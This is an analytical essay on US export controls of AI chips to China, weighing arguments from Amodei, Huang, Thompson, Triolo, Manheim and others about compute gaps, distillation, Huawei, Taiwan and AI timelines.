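A Chinese company can learn a lot from an American model without having its weights. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude, Anthropic's model, in three months. IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of the 13-month lag expected of Chinese labs, about as much as quadrupling their chips would.

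Distillation can improve a lab's models, but it doesn't give the lab more chips to run them on. A Chinese company with the same model as an American one but a sixteenth of the chips could run only a sixteenth as many copies. On IFP's numbers, distillation makes Chinese models roughly as good as a quarter of American compute would produce, but Chinese labs still have only a sixteenth of American compute to run them.

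This matters most if AI systems work in large numbers without people. Amodei imagines 100 million of them in one country, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to weapons research and so on. A rival with the same model and a sixteenth of the chips could run about six million. The gap could widen if many of the copies are doing AI research. City Journal objected to H20 sales for this reason, since the H20 is weak at training but good at running models. Nvidia had at least 1.3 million H20s destined for Chinese buyers, which would have been the largest single block of inference chips in China.

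The argument is weaker for tasks that need only a few copies. A small group that wants a model to find one flaw in a bank's software may not need to run many copies at once. The same goes for some of the biological and cyber risks that officials cited in 2022, for which a Chinese model six months behind may be good enough.

### A fixed limit and a rising frontier

Nvidia's best chips keep improving, so if BIS leaves the controls' performance limit unchanged, the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy will grow. The table shows this gap in TPP, the unit BIS uses, for Nvidia's best chip in three different years. According to City Journal, the B30A, an Nvidia chip proposed for China, has 12 times the performance of the H20, and two B30As approximate a B300. A B300 would therefore have about 24 times the performance of an H20.

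| Chip | Year | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 limit | Compared with the H20 (2,368) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 times | 2.1 times |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | 6.7 times |
| B300 | 2025 | about 57,000 | about 12 times | about 24 times |

A Chinese company can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, though it has to pay for more electricity and link more chips together. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits and used them for AI. The limit also applies only to imports. Once Huawei can make large numbers of chips better than those BIS allows, the gap will depend on Chinese factories and the limit will no longer matter much.

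For the gap to keep widening, administrations also have to leave the limit alone. The January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales undid years of widening. Supporters of the controls can reasonably answer that a government abandoning a policy does not mean the policy failed. But anyone who counts on the gap to widen has to allow for the chance that a president will trade it away.

### Selling chips while they are scarce

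Export bans usually cost the exporter sales, but while AI chips are in short supply, Nvidia loses far fewer, because other customers buy the chips it can't sell to China. Each chip it does sell to China during the shortage is one that an American company goes without. Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses, says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027, according to 80,000 Hours.

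Suppose American labs have 160 units of compute and Chinese labs have 10. If Nvidia makes ten extra units and sells them to China, the American advantage falls from 16-fold to 8-fold. If it takes those ten units from American customers instead, the advantage falls to 7.5-fold. Nearly all of the drop comes from doubling China's compute, so a chip shortage makes a sale to China only slightly more dangerous. But a shortage also removes most of the reason for the sale, because Nvidia would have earned about the same money at home.

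Senator Jim Banks's proposed GAIN AI Act would write the scarcity argument into law by giving American buyers the right of first refusal. The H200 policy has a similar condition on production capacity, but it is hard to check when chips for both markets come from the same foundry and use memory from the same few suppliers. The argument holds only while chips are scarce, and if supply catches up with demand in a few years, refusing to sell will cost revenue again. It is therefore much stronger for people with short timelines than for people with long ones.

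### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

In December 2024 DeepSeek released its V3 model, which came close to the best American models on some tasks. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on training it. In January 2025 the company released R1, a version that reasons at length before answering, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

Many people, including Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and suggested that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to get more out of limited computing power.

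Amodei answered that V3 was roughly what the trend predicted. If costs fall fourfold a year, and V3 was about a factor of two worse than the American models, it should have cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. He did not think the true saving was larger than that. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and DeepSeek's $6 million for V3 left out the research behind it. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had.

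Amodei thought R1 even less surprising. The method behind it, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, was so new that spending an extra million dollars brought large gains. He thought any lab with a good base model could do this for a while, but he expected the cost to rise quickly. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a repost of the essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that Amodei had ignored R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error without worked examples from people. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests considered R1-Zero much more important than R1. If R1-Zero was also new to the American labs, DeepSeek had done more than follow them.

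The 50,000 chips were reportedly a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. H800s were legal until October 2023 and H20s were still legal, but DeepSeek could only have got H100s through smuggling. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls. R1 therefore mostly shows what a talented company could do with chips that the controls had not yet stopped. That makes it poor evidence that the controls failed, but it also cannot show that they work. Amodei claims that it does, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. The mix shows that the controls changed which chips DeepSeek used, but not that they slowed it down.

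Supporters of the controls often cite a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. One supporter, in written answers to a congressional committee (US Congress, 2025), added that Liang had said Chinese labs needed up to four times as much compute to match American ones. That figure makes Chinese labs less efficient than American ones, which counts against the theory that scarcity had made them better. But Liang's remarks came before V3, and DeepSeek may have closed much of that gap since.

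Events since 2025 are a better test than R1. Amodei predicted that the chip gap would grow greatly with the next generation of data centres, and IFP's 16-fold estimate suggests that it did. The comparisons differ, though, because Amodei compared one Chinese company with the major American labs, while IFP compared groups. The controls are also not the only cause of the gap. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they could not have bought as many chips even without controls.

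The lag in model quality has hardly changed, however. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, and 80,000 Hours puts the current lag at six and a half. On IFP's curve, a compute gap that widened from two- or threefold to 16-fold should have added eight to ten months to the lag. Supporters of the controls say that copying hid the effect. ChinaTalk adds that American labs often keep their best models internal for months, so the true lag is probably about two months longer than release dates suggest. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to genuine innovations in Chinese labs' papers, which American researchers recognise. But ChinaTalk,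 citing Epoch's Anson Ho, argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more such innovations.

The stable lag is the best evidence against the short-timelines case, but it does not refute it, because a 16-fold gap in the compute available to run models remains even if the models are equally good. The lag suggests that supporters should expect the controls to limit how much AI China can use more than how good that AI is.

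### Whether the lead would last, and whether anyone would use it

Leads in AI have often been short. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first. Knowing that something is possible helps others reproduce it. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg's research arm found in 2026 that the gap between the US and China had shrunk to 6 percent, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.

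One reply, from ChinaTalk, is that if American labs held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap between them might not change much. Another is Anthropic's report that, on early evidence, its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Neither reply helps much if Chinese labs get the technique from researchers who change jobs or from stolen files.

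Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the United States would ever use its lead to be careful. People in Washington told her that stricter controls would put the country far enough ahead to feel comfortable about slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far that was. Her *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that the obstacle is mostly psychological, since Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is about to win. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the controls but dislikes Amodei's adversarial tone and his apparent commitment to racing. President Trump, who decides what happens to the controls, has attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

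ChinaTalk responds that American labs would lose less time by slowing down than people think. By IFP's ratio, giving up half of their compute would set them back a little over three months. A 13-month lead could absorb that loss, but it would use up half of a lead of six or seven months. A slowdown is therefore possible, but this does not address Qian's point that politicians may never choose one.

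The controls may also make it harder to agree on a slowdown with China, which Amodei wants as a third step. Beijing's commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Stan reported that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained to the *Global Times* that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for its September steps toward an incident hotline with Beijing. Those talks went ahead with the controls in place, so the controls are compatible with at least that much cooperation, though a slowdown would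 require far more of China than a hotline.

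## The case that controls backfire if transformative AI is far off

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in early 2025 that the restrictions would hand China victory in the long run, "unless AI does something in the short-term". ICLE, a law and economics research centre, quotes the line without endorsing it. In its scenario where AI develops slowly, the controls mostly cost companies like Nvidia revenue while China becomes self-sufficient sooner.

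People who argue this way usually agree with Amodei that computing power matters. But they think that over a decade or more, Chinese chipmakers' gains from the controls outweigh the computing power Chinese AI labs lose in the meantime.

### A guaranteed market for Huawei

A new chipmaker's biggest problem is finding customers. Its early chips are worse than Nvidia's and hardly any software runs on them, so few companies buy them, and without sales it earns little and learns little about the chips' faults. Export controls solve this problem for Huawei. If Alibaba cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, it buys Huawei's Ascend chips, and its engineers write the missing software. SMIC, which manufactures the chips, then gets enough orders to learn how to make them with fewer defects.

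Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, predicted something like this in 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. He expected China to invest in the high-precision components it had until then left to other countries. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, he thought Huawei's Ascend chips could become a real competitor, particularly for inference. He believed Huawei could raise the memory bandwidth that inference depends on, even with its current factory process. But BIS had restricted high-bandwidth memory less than three months earlier, so raising bandwidth may have been harder than he allowed.

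Dylan Patel thinks the effect reaches well beyond AI chips. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*), he said the controls had slowed China's work on 5- and 3-nanometre chips but sped up its production of 45- and 90-nanometre ones, which manage power in cars and household devices. Beijing had lost access to the best chips and worried that it would lose the ordinary ones next.

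The obvious reply is that Beijing was going to build up its own chip industry anyway. Patel himself mentioned a 2015 plan, seven years before the controls, to make 80 percent of China's semiconductors at home. He also put Chinese chip subsidies at about $200 billion a year. Jensen Huang, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), valued the whole Chinese market for Nvidia's products at about $50 billion a year. If both figures are roughly right, the ban helps Huawei less by increasing its revenue than by bringing it demanding customers, which subsidies can't provide.

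Scarcity may also have made Chinese AI labs better at software. In his January 2025 "DeepSeek FAQ" (quoted in Willison, 2025), Thompson pointed out that DeepSeek had designed its model and training system around the slow links between H800 chips. He thought that with H100s it would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations. Muffett, recommending the piece in a blog post also titled *DeepSeek FAQ*, concluded from it that DeepSeek had succeeded because of the controls rather than in spite of them.

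This is probably the weakest part of the case. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Thompson expected American companies to borrow them. If a method halves the number of chips a model needs, a lab with 16 times as many chips can use it too and keeps its 16-fold lead in compute.

### Lost sales and lost research

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells one million or ten million. Revenue from an extra customer therefore goes largely to profit and research, and losing a customer mainly reduces those. Huang told Thompson that the April 2025 restriction on the H20 had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion and give up $15 billion of sales.

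Nvidia can bear this loss while chips are scarce. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has put its revenue at $60 billion a quarter, so Huang's $50 billion a year is roughly a fifth of its current revenue. The loss would hurt more if AI progress were slower, the boom had faded, and Nvidia needed every large market to pay for its next generation of chips.

Toolmakers are in a worse position. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026), expects the October 2022 controls to "cripple" American companies in this industry, one of the few in which the United States still does advanced manufacturing. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on China, so his clients may share the toolmakers' interests. He also cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study that found the controls impose significant costs on the American firms that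 make the restricted technology.

Triolo adds that the controls cut off the people who knew most about China's progress. American firms had to pull their staff out of Chinese chip factories, and the industry lost much of its knowledge of what those factories could do. He also complains that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the 2022 rules.

### Huang's case for keeping developers on Nvidia

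Huang thinks losing developers matters more than losing sales. A computing platform with many users attracts programmers, who write better software for it, which attracts more users. Huang says about half the world's AI developers are in China. If they cannot get Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's, and Huawei's platform will start to grow in the same way.

Huang developed the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, while he was Nvidia's chief executive. China is the largest contributor of open AI models, which anyone can download and run, and Huang said these were built on Nvidia's technology. He fears that DeepSeek will one day release a model on Huawei's chips first, which he called "a horrible outcome for our nation". Customers in India, the Middle East or Africa who wanted the best free model would then find that it ran best on Chinese hardware, and Nvidia would lose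 sales there as well as in China.

Nvidia has a lot of money at stake here. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* went through the layers of the AI industry, from chips to applications, and concluded that only Nvidia and AMD gain commercially from selling AI chips to China. Huang's financial interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to examine how hard it is for users to leave Nvidia's platform.

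Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang answered that moving a model takes a lot of work, and that most customers want something that performs well out of the box. Patel observed that Tesla and Apple had sold many cars and phones in China, yet Chinese companies still overtook them there. Huang replied that buyers can change car brands overnight, whereas computing platforms such as x86 and ARM, the processor families in most PCs and phones, have kept their users for decades.

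A hospital in Kenya will probably run whatever works without modification, while a company that spends billions on chips can afford to rewrite its software. Alibaba and ByteDance are in the second group, and Thompson says Chinese tech companies have the skill to make Huawei's Ascend chips work. Selling them Nvidia chips might therefore slow their move to Huawei without preventing it, especially if Beijing is pushing them to switch.

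In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that whose chip runs a model matters much less than what the model can do, and that Chinese factories will lack the capacity to compete seriously in chip sales for a long time. This answers Huang well for the late 2020s, but it applies less to 2040, when Huawei may have chips to spare.

Huang cited telecoms as a precedent. He said policies like the ones Patel favoured had driven the American telecoms equipment industry out of most of the world, so that the United States no longer controls its own networks. He did not name the policies, and the collapse of the telecoms boom in 2001 probably did more damage than any export rule. Huawei's rise also weakens his argument, because it became a rival and the world's largest maker of network equipment while it could still buy American chips.

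### Many weak chips and a few critical years

Huang also argues that the controls keep little compute from China today. He says AI work splits easily across many processors, so a country with plenty of electricity can connect four or ten times as many weak chips and get the same result, and that China has empty data centres with power already connected. When Patel estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C has between a third and half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that Chinese companies use twice as many.

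Cheap electricity makes up for inefficient chips, but China still has to make them. Huang claimed that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, far above the American government's estimate of what SMIC could produce. He also equated China's 7-nanometre chips with Hopper, the generation of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's 7-nanometre chip was the older A100, which has less than a third of the H100's TPP, although a newer design on the same process could outperform the A100.

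Huang also argued that China already has more than enough compute for the cyberattacks Patel feared, so more chips would not increase the danger. Patel answered that there is no such threshold, because every extra chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. ChinaTalk sides with Patel and notes that discovering better algorithms, Huang's favourite remedy, also takes compute.

Patel then asked how Chinese companies could prefer Nvidia's chips because they are better, yet manage just as well without them. "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," Huang said. His answer is coherent, but he concedes a good deal to supporters of export controls. If Nvidia's chips are better than the alternative, selling them gives China more computing power than it would otherwise have, at least until Huawei catches up.

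The two came closest to discussing timelines when Patel granted that China might eventually out-manufacture everybody, but said there were "these few critical years" first. Huang replied that if the next years were critical, then all the world's AI models had to be built on American technology during that time. Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese lab from launching attacks with a powerful model. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang said. He wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk called this "willfully naïve", recalling that a hacking truce between Presidents Obama and Xi had lasted perhaps three months.

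Huang told Patel that in a few years Washington will want to export American technology to India and Africa and will find Chinese standards there. He may well be right, but this matters little to someone who expects an AI system to be able to cripple a country's infrastructure before then.

### Sell the chips, deny the tools

Thompson proposes letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting TSMC make chips designed by Huawei and others. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking tools, so that SMIC and other Chinese factories fall further behind. Huawei's founder has reportedly told Xi Jinping that the company does not need foreign chipmakers, but Thompson thinks it would send its orders to TSMC if it could. SMIC would then lose the production volume and sense of emergency that the current controls give it.

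He told Huang in 2025 that limiting chips while selling China the equipment to make them was "precisely backwards", partly because chips are much harder to track than large machines. His plan resembles the Biden officials' first idea of banning only chipmaking equipment, but would also let TSMC make chips for Huawei again. He describes some of his ideas as distasteful and even "downright dangerous", and accepts that the plan would "unleash China in terms of AI".

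Selling China more chips makes sense if transformative AI is far off, because China gets more compute for the next few years, before AI becomes decisive, but has a weaker chip industry for decades afterwards. If transformative AI is close, the same policy is nearly the worst available, because China gets the extra compute when AI becomes decisive.

The plan also requires Beijing's cooperation, but Beijing held back most of the H200s that Washington had cleared for sale. Although Thompson's argument rests on what Huawei and Alibaba would choose if Beijing left them alone, a government committed to self-sufficiency can limit imports and protect SMIC's orders whatever Washington offers to sell.

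The tool ban could also backfire, as the chip ban might. If Chinese factories cannot buy from Applied Materials, they have to buy from Chinese toolmakers, who then get a guaranteed market. Triolo says this has already happened and that Chinese toolmakers now compete with American firms abroad. Thompson accepts this risk. His plan works only if lithography machines and other tools are much harder to copy than chip designs, which is plausible but far from certain over twenty years. ChinaTalk, which opposes selling the chips, agrees with him about tools. It supports the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the tool controls to all of China instead of named companies and would restrict the servicing of machines already installed there.

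Triolo would loosen both. His main complaint is that Washington set fixed numerical limits that industry had already passed. In October 2022 it treated 16- and 14-nanometre processors as advanced, although leading companies were already making them at 7 and 5. He prefers a sliding scale, under which the best chip Nvidia may sell to China improves along with the best chip it sells elsewhere. The H200 has a little over a quarter of the TPP of Nvidia's B300, so a rule that always allowed about a quarter of the best chip's TPP would have permitted it.

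Under a sliding scale, Chinese companies will buy the permitted chip only if it is better than Huawei's, and in that case it raises their computing power. If it is worse, Nvidia sells nothing and keeps no developers. Washington can therefore keep Nvidia in the market only by letting China gain some computing power, though it can choose how much.

### Taiwan

Thompson's strongest argument for reopening TSMC to China is that it would discourage an attack on Taiwan. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, but a war would almost certainly wreck TSMC's factories, so China has a reason not to attack as long as it needs them. Thompson warned in 2020, when Washington barred Huawei from TSMC, that the cut-off would weaken this deterrent. By 2025 he thought the United States had made China less dependent on Taiwan while the American AI industry had become completely dependent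 on it.

If the controls succeed, they could also make an attack more attractive. Thompson argues that Beijing can wait for now because its military and industrial advantages grow every year. But if it saw the United States approaching an AI system that would win wars, and its own companies could not get the chips to build one, it would do better to act early. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, written after the H200 decision, he says China's best strategy would then be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. Triolo made much the same argument in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* in 2025, and added that either country might attack the other's data centres.

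This argument also applies if transformative AI is near. It is strongest under the assumptions of people like Amodei, because the closer and more decisive powerful AI appears, the more Beijing has to gain by stopping it. Anyone who supports the controls because they expect such AI by 2030 has to weigh the added risk of war against the benefits.

The size of that risk is very hard to estimate. The controls cover advanced chips and blacklisted companies, so China still relies on TSMC for many ordinary chips. Dylan Patel also said that in a war the United States could close the Strait of Malacca, through which China imports raw materials, and that threat would remain even if TSMC no longer existed. Triolo himself doubted that officials in Beijing had thought through the idea of a decisive AI advantage.

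Thompson's plan might also weaken deterrence from the American side. He wants to subsidise chip factories in the United States, and he concedes that Taiwan sees TSMC as a way to guarantee American protection. The more chips the United States makes at home, the less it loses by staying out of a war over Taiwan. However, it could not replace Taiwan's chips quickly. Dylan Patel thought that bringing the whole semiconductor industry to the United States would take a decade and a trillion dollars, and that TSMC's Arizona factories would stop producing within a couple of years if they lost the company's research centre in Taiwan.

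### Has AI progress plateaued?

Most of these writers argue that the costs of the controls grow with time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (26 February 2026) also gives a reason to think there will be plenty of time. It accepts that a blockade on the best chips might make sense if superintelligence were imminent, because a delay of a few years could then give the United States a permanent advantage. But it claims that "AI scaling seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on selected benchmarks and no dramatic breakthroughs. It says that leading models have become hard to tell apart and that future gains will come from useful applications such as coding and legal tools. It argues that China could build those as well, citing GLM-5, a Chinese coding model that it says relied entirely on domestic chips.

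The evidence since then is against a plateau. In April, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding security flaws. Patel said on his podcast that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, in every major operating system and browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the top score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, slightly faster than the average of about 14 points a year since late 2024.

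ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, shows a sharper change. It puts models into unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, and the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra had scored 62.7 percent in its standard setup. Developers can train towards a test once they know it exists, so the jump in scores overstates the general improvement, but that improvement is still hard to call modest.

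Brookings could fall back on the narrower claim that progress continues but no longer comes from ever more compute. Huang said something similar when he told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly mundane hardware. If that is right, the chip ban may do little to stop a Chinese lab from training such a model. Patel's main worry was how many copies the lab could run, and the ban would still limit that.

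The plateau claim fails, but transformative AI could still be far off. Steady gains on an index are compatible with its arrival in 2028 or in 2040, because nobody knows what score corresponds to a system that can do most cognitive work. Someone who still expects it late can keep the rest of the argument, but they need a better reason for that timeline than Brookings gave. A sudden jump also doesn't guarantee a lasting lead. Although it supports controls, ChinaTalk expects the advantage from a model like Mythos to be short, since defenders can isolate important networks and secure their communications.

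Huawei's gains in its home market, toolmakers' loss of research money and developers' drift away from Nvidia all take years to build up. They can happen even if AI doesn't stall, but faster progress leaves less time for them. Triolo thinks a decisive military advantage from AI is theoretical and five to ten years away. On that timeline, some of these harms would matter, but a Chinese chip shortage might still matter more.

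The chip controls have already had one harmful effect, whatever happens to AI. In April 2025 Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems use. Triolo blames the chip controls for pushing Beijing to build this licensing system in earnest, and expects it to constrain American policy towards China for a decade.

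## Two positions for which the arrival date is not decisive

At least two groups would take the same position on the export controls whether transformative AI is close or decades away. One would keep the controls, and the other would drop them. Neither fits a claim by Sriram Krishnan, who has advised the Trump White House on AI. After Huang's interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Krishnan claimed that people who expected the leading labs to reach AGI within a few years would side with Patel, and that the rest would be more sympathetic to Huang. He invited anyone who didn't fit the pattern to say so.

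### Why some supporters would keep the controls on long timelines

Mowshowitz, who quotes Krishnan, is in the first group. He thinks Huang's case is completely unconvincing to anyone who finds AGI plausible within about ten years, and that people who expect it later should be more open to the case but still reject it. In his view, the case is strong only for someone who believes it hardly matters who holds most of the compute or whose models people use, and such a person should be betting against Nvidia's shares. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares, so his conclusion runs against his financial interest.

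His case starts from what AI can already do. Dean Ball, a policy writer who favours fast AI development, made the same point after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, arguing that nobody needs to believe in AGI to see that AI is already strategically important. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. On this view, the controls bring benefits every year, whether or not transformative AI ever arrives.

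Against cyberattacks, the controls can delay a Chinese model as good as Mythos or limit how widely Chinese hackers use one. The delay is probably about half a year, judging by the usual lag of Chinese models. Defenders can fix a lot of software in that time, but hospitals and utilities often run unpatched systems for years. Once the model exists, the controls mainly limit campaigns with thousands of targets. Mowshowitz dismisses Huang's alternative, an agreement not to use AI for attacks, because Chinese labs publish their models. Even if China kept the agreement, North Korea could download them.

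These early gains don't rule out a crossover date, so Mowshowitz needs two more claims.

One position is that an early lead compounds. If China buys more chips, its companies can use better models, and more of them, to design chips and lithography machines. Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, lists ordinary ways this happens for whichever country leads: better chip design software, compilers that get more work out of the same chip, more efficient cooling and new materials. None of these requires AI that replaces researchers. But the compounding may be slow. If, to use invented numbers, American chips improved by 35 percent a year with the help of better AI and Chinese chips by 30 percent, the American lead would grow by about 46 percent over ten years. That is useful, but a large subsidy might win back as much.

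The other claim, which Amodei shares, is that selling chips to China has no long-run benefit for the US. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to limit Nvidia's sales whenever they threaten Huawei, so that "you only get to make sales that are a mistake." If he is right, the chip ban has almost no long-run downside and no crossover date. This is the first group's best argument, but it assumes that Beijing can judge well when foreign chips are hurting Huawei, and that it will put Huawei ahead of China's AI companies, which want the better chips.

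The controls may also harm American firms less than critics fear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper about governments that give up safety rules to win an AI race, cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation. But two years of controls is too short a period to show much about their effects over twenty. Ball found Huang's arguments weak, but he complained that young AI policy researchers struggle to be taken seriously unless they support the controls. If he is right, the case against the controls may look weaker in print than it is.

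### Manheim's case against chip policy, and what changed his mind

David Manheim, who studies AI risk and policy, argued in a 2025 forum post that chip policy, including both export controls and subsidies for American chip factories, matters little on any timeline.

If AI takes off soon, he wrote, earlier decisions have already settled where the chips will be, because new factories and power plants change little before 2028. If AI develops gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5 percent a year to economic growth by 2030, it will spread around the world long before the difference in growth gives any country a decisive advantage. The outcome then depends on who uses AI most. Chinese companies might automate their factories with American AI agents while regulation kept American companies from doing the same, and China would then get the growth regardless of who owned the chips.

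Manheim also thought chips would go wherever they earned the most, and that a ban works like a large tax. He compared it to the sanctions on Russian oil, which still finds buyers. Cheap electricity would help China too. He estimated that a chip a quarter as efficient is still the better choice for inference if power costs less than a quarter as much.

That last calculation leaves out the price of the chip. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips for $1 billion come to about $20,000 each. An H100 running at full power uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $600 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $3,000 over five years. Even free electricity would therefore do little for a company that can't get enough chips.

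Wildeford replied that timelines are not simply short or long. He thought China could largely catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but probably not before, which leaves a decade in which the controls matter a great deal. He also denied that use and ownership are separate. A country short of chips can run fewer models for its own firms, and the AI it does use is more likely to come from American data centres under American control. As for oil, he pointed out that Russia had been selling its crude for $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price, so sanctions can hurt even when they leak. Chip controls can likewise work even if some chips get through some of the time.

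Manheim granted that his two cases were too simple. Someone else had also persuaded him that it matters where chips are made, because a buyer can't verify that a chip has no hidden backdoor, and American and Chinese companies fear different backdoors. But he kept most of his conclusion:

- If AI takes off after 2035, he expected Chinese investment to swamp Western production.
- If it takes two to six years, the factories are mostly settled, and smuggling and rented chips will undermine an embargo.
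- If it is faster still, controls can preserve only a very short lead. The world would then need cooperation to avoid losing control of AI, and fights over hardware would do more harm than good.

He ended by calling the question "very much unclear" and asking for more explicit reasoning about timelines.

Erich Grunewald, who has written about chip smuggling, then disputed the facts. He cited an industry estimate that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking tools in 2025, against about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. On these figures China would not overwhelm its four main rivals, but it would still spend more than half as much as all of them combined, which is some cause for concern. Manheim answered that Beijing would subsidise more as the embargo went on, and could wait longer for a return than Western investors.

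Manheim had assumed that Chinese companies could rent computing power. Grunewald explained why this is hard on a large scale. Leading developers build their own data centres or sign exclusive partnerships with cloud companies, and the controls deny Chinese developers both, unless they smuggle chips. Chinese privacy law also makes foreign clouds harder to use. Washington could probably cut off China's access to most of the world's rentable chips, and in a conflict a government can seize the machines on its territory.

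Manheim wrote that he had "updated substantially" towards this view. He added a note to his post saying that Grunewald's points should materially change its conclusions, and that chip production policy might still not matter but export controls probably would.

He may have conceded slightly too much about renting. Chinese companies could still use chips in Southeast Asian data centres until BIS moved to close that route in November 2026. But the new rule is the step Grunewald said Washington could take. Neither man persuaded the other about adoption. A government can both restrict chip exports and remove obstacles to using AI at home, so Manheim's point is mainly a warning against neglecting adoption.

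### How long a control takes to work

Grunewald also separated the controls by how quickly they act. A company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install AI chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them, for a total of 12 to 30 months, which he rounded to one or two years. The effect on inference comes sooner, because a finished model can run on new chips as soon as they are installed.

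Controls on chipmaking tools take longer because they first have to reduce what factories produce. Grunewald based his estimate on the 2019 ban on selling EUV machines to China, which he thought was visibly holding back SMIC by 2023. He added a year or two for the chips to reach AI developers, for a total of five or six years, so he expected tool controls imposed in 2025 to start affecting Chinese AI around 2030. Controls on memory and chip design software should fall somewhere in between.

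Stockpiles can lengthen the first lag. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, chip specialists Chris Miller and Lennart Heim discuss why the controls had not yet stopped Chinese labs from training good models. The best systems of the time used around 20,000 chips, and China had enough in stock for that. The shortage should become visible once a training run takes millions of chips.

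The table applies Grunewald's lags to three arrival dates, taking one to two years for chips and five for tools.

| Transformative AI arrives in | Last year a new chip control could still matter | Last year a new tool control could still matter | How long the 2025 tool controls have affected Chinese AI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2026 or 2027 | 2023 | Not yet |
| 2031 | 2029 or 2030 | 2026 | About one year |
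| 2036 | 2034 or 2035 | 2031 | About six years |

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Manheim's claim that it is too late holds for factories and chipmaking tools but not for chips. Tightening the ban on tools today would not help, and only the tool controls from 2023 and earlier can. Decisions about selling chips still matter a lot, because an H200 that reaches Alibaba in early 2027 could be running models by the end of that year.

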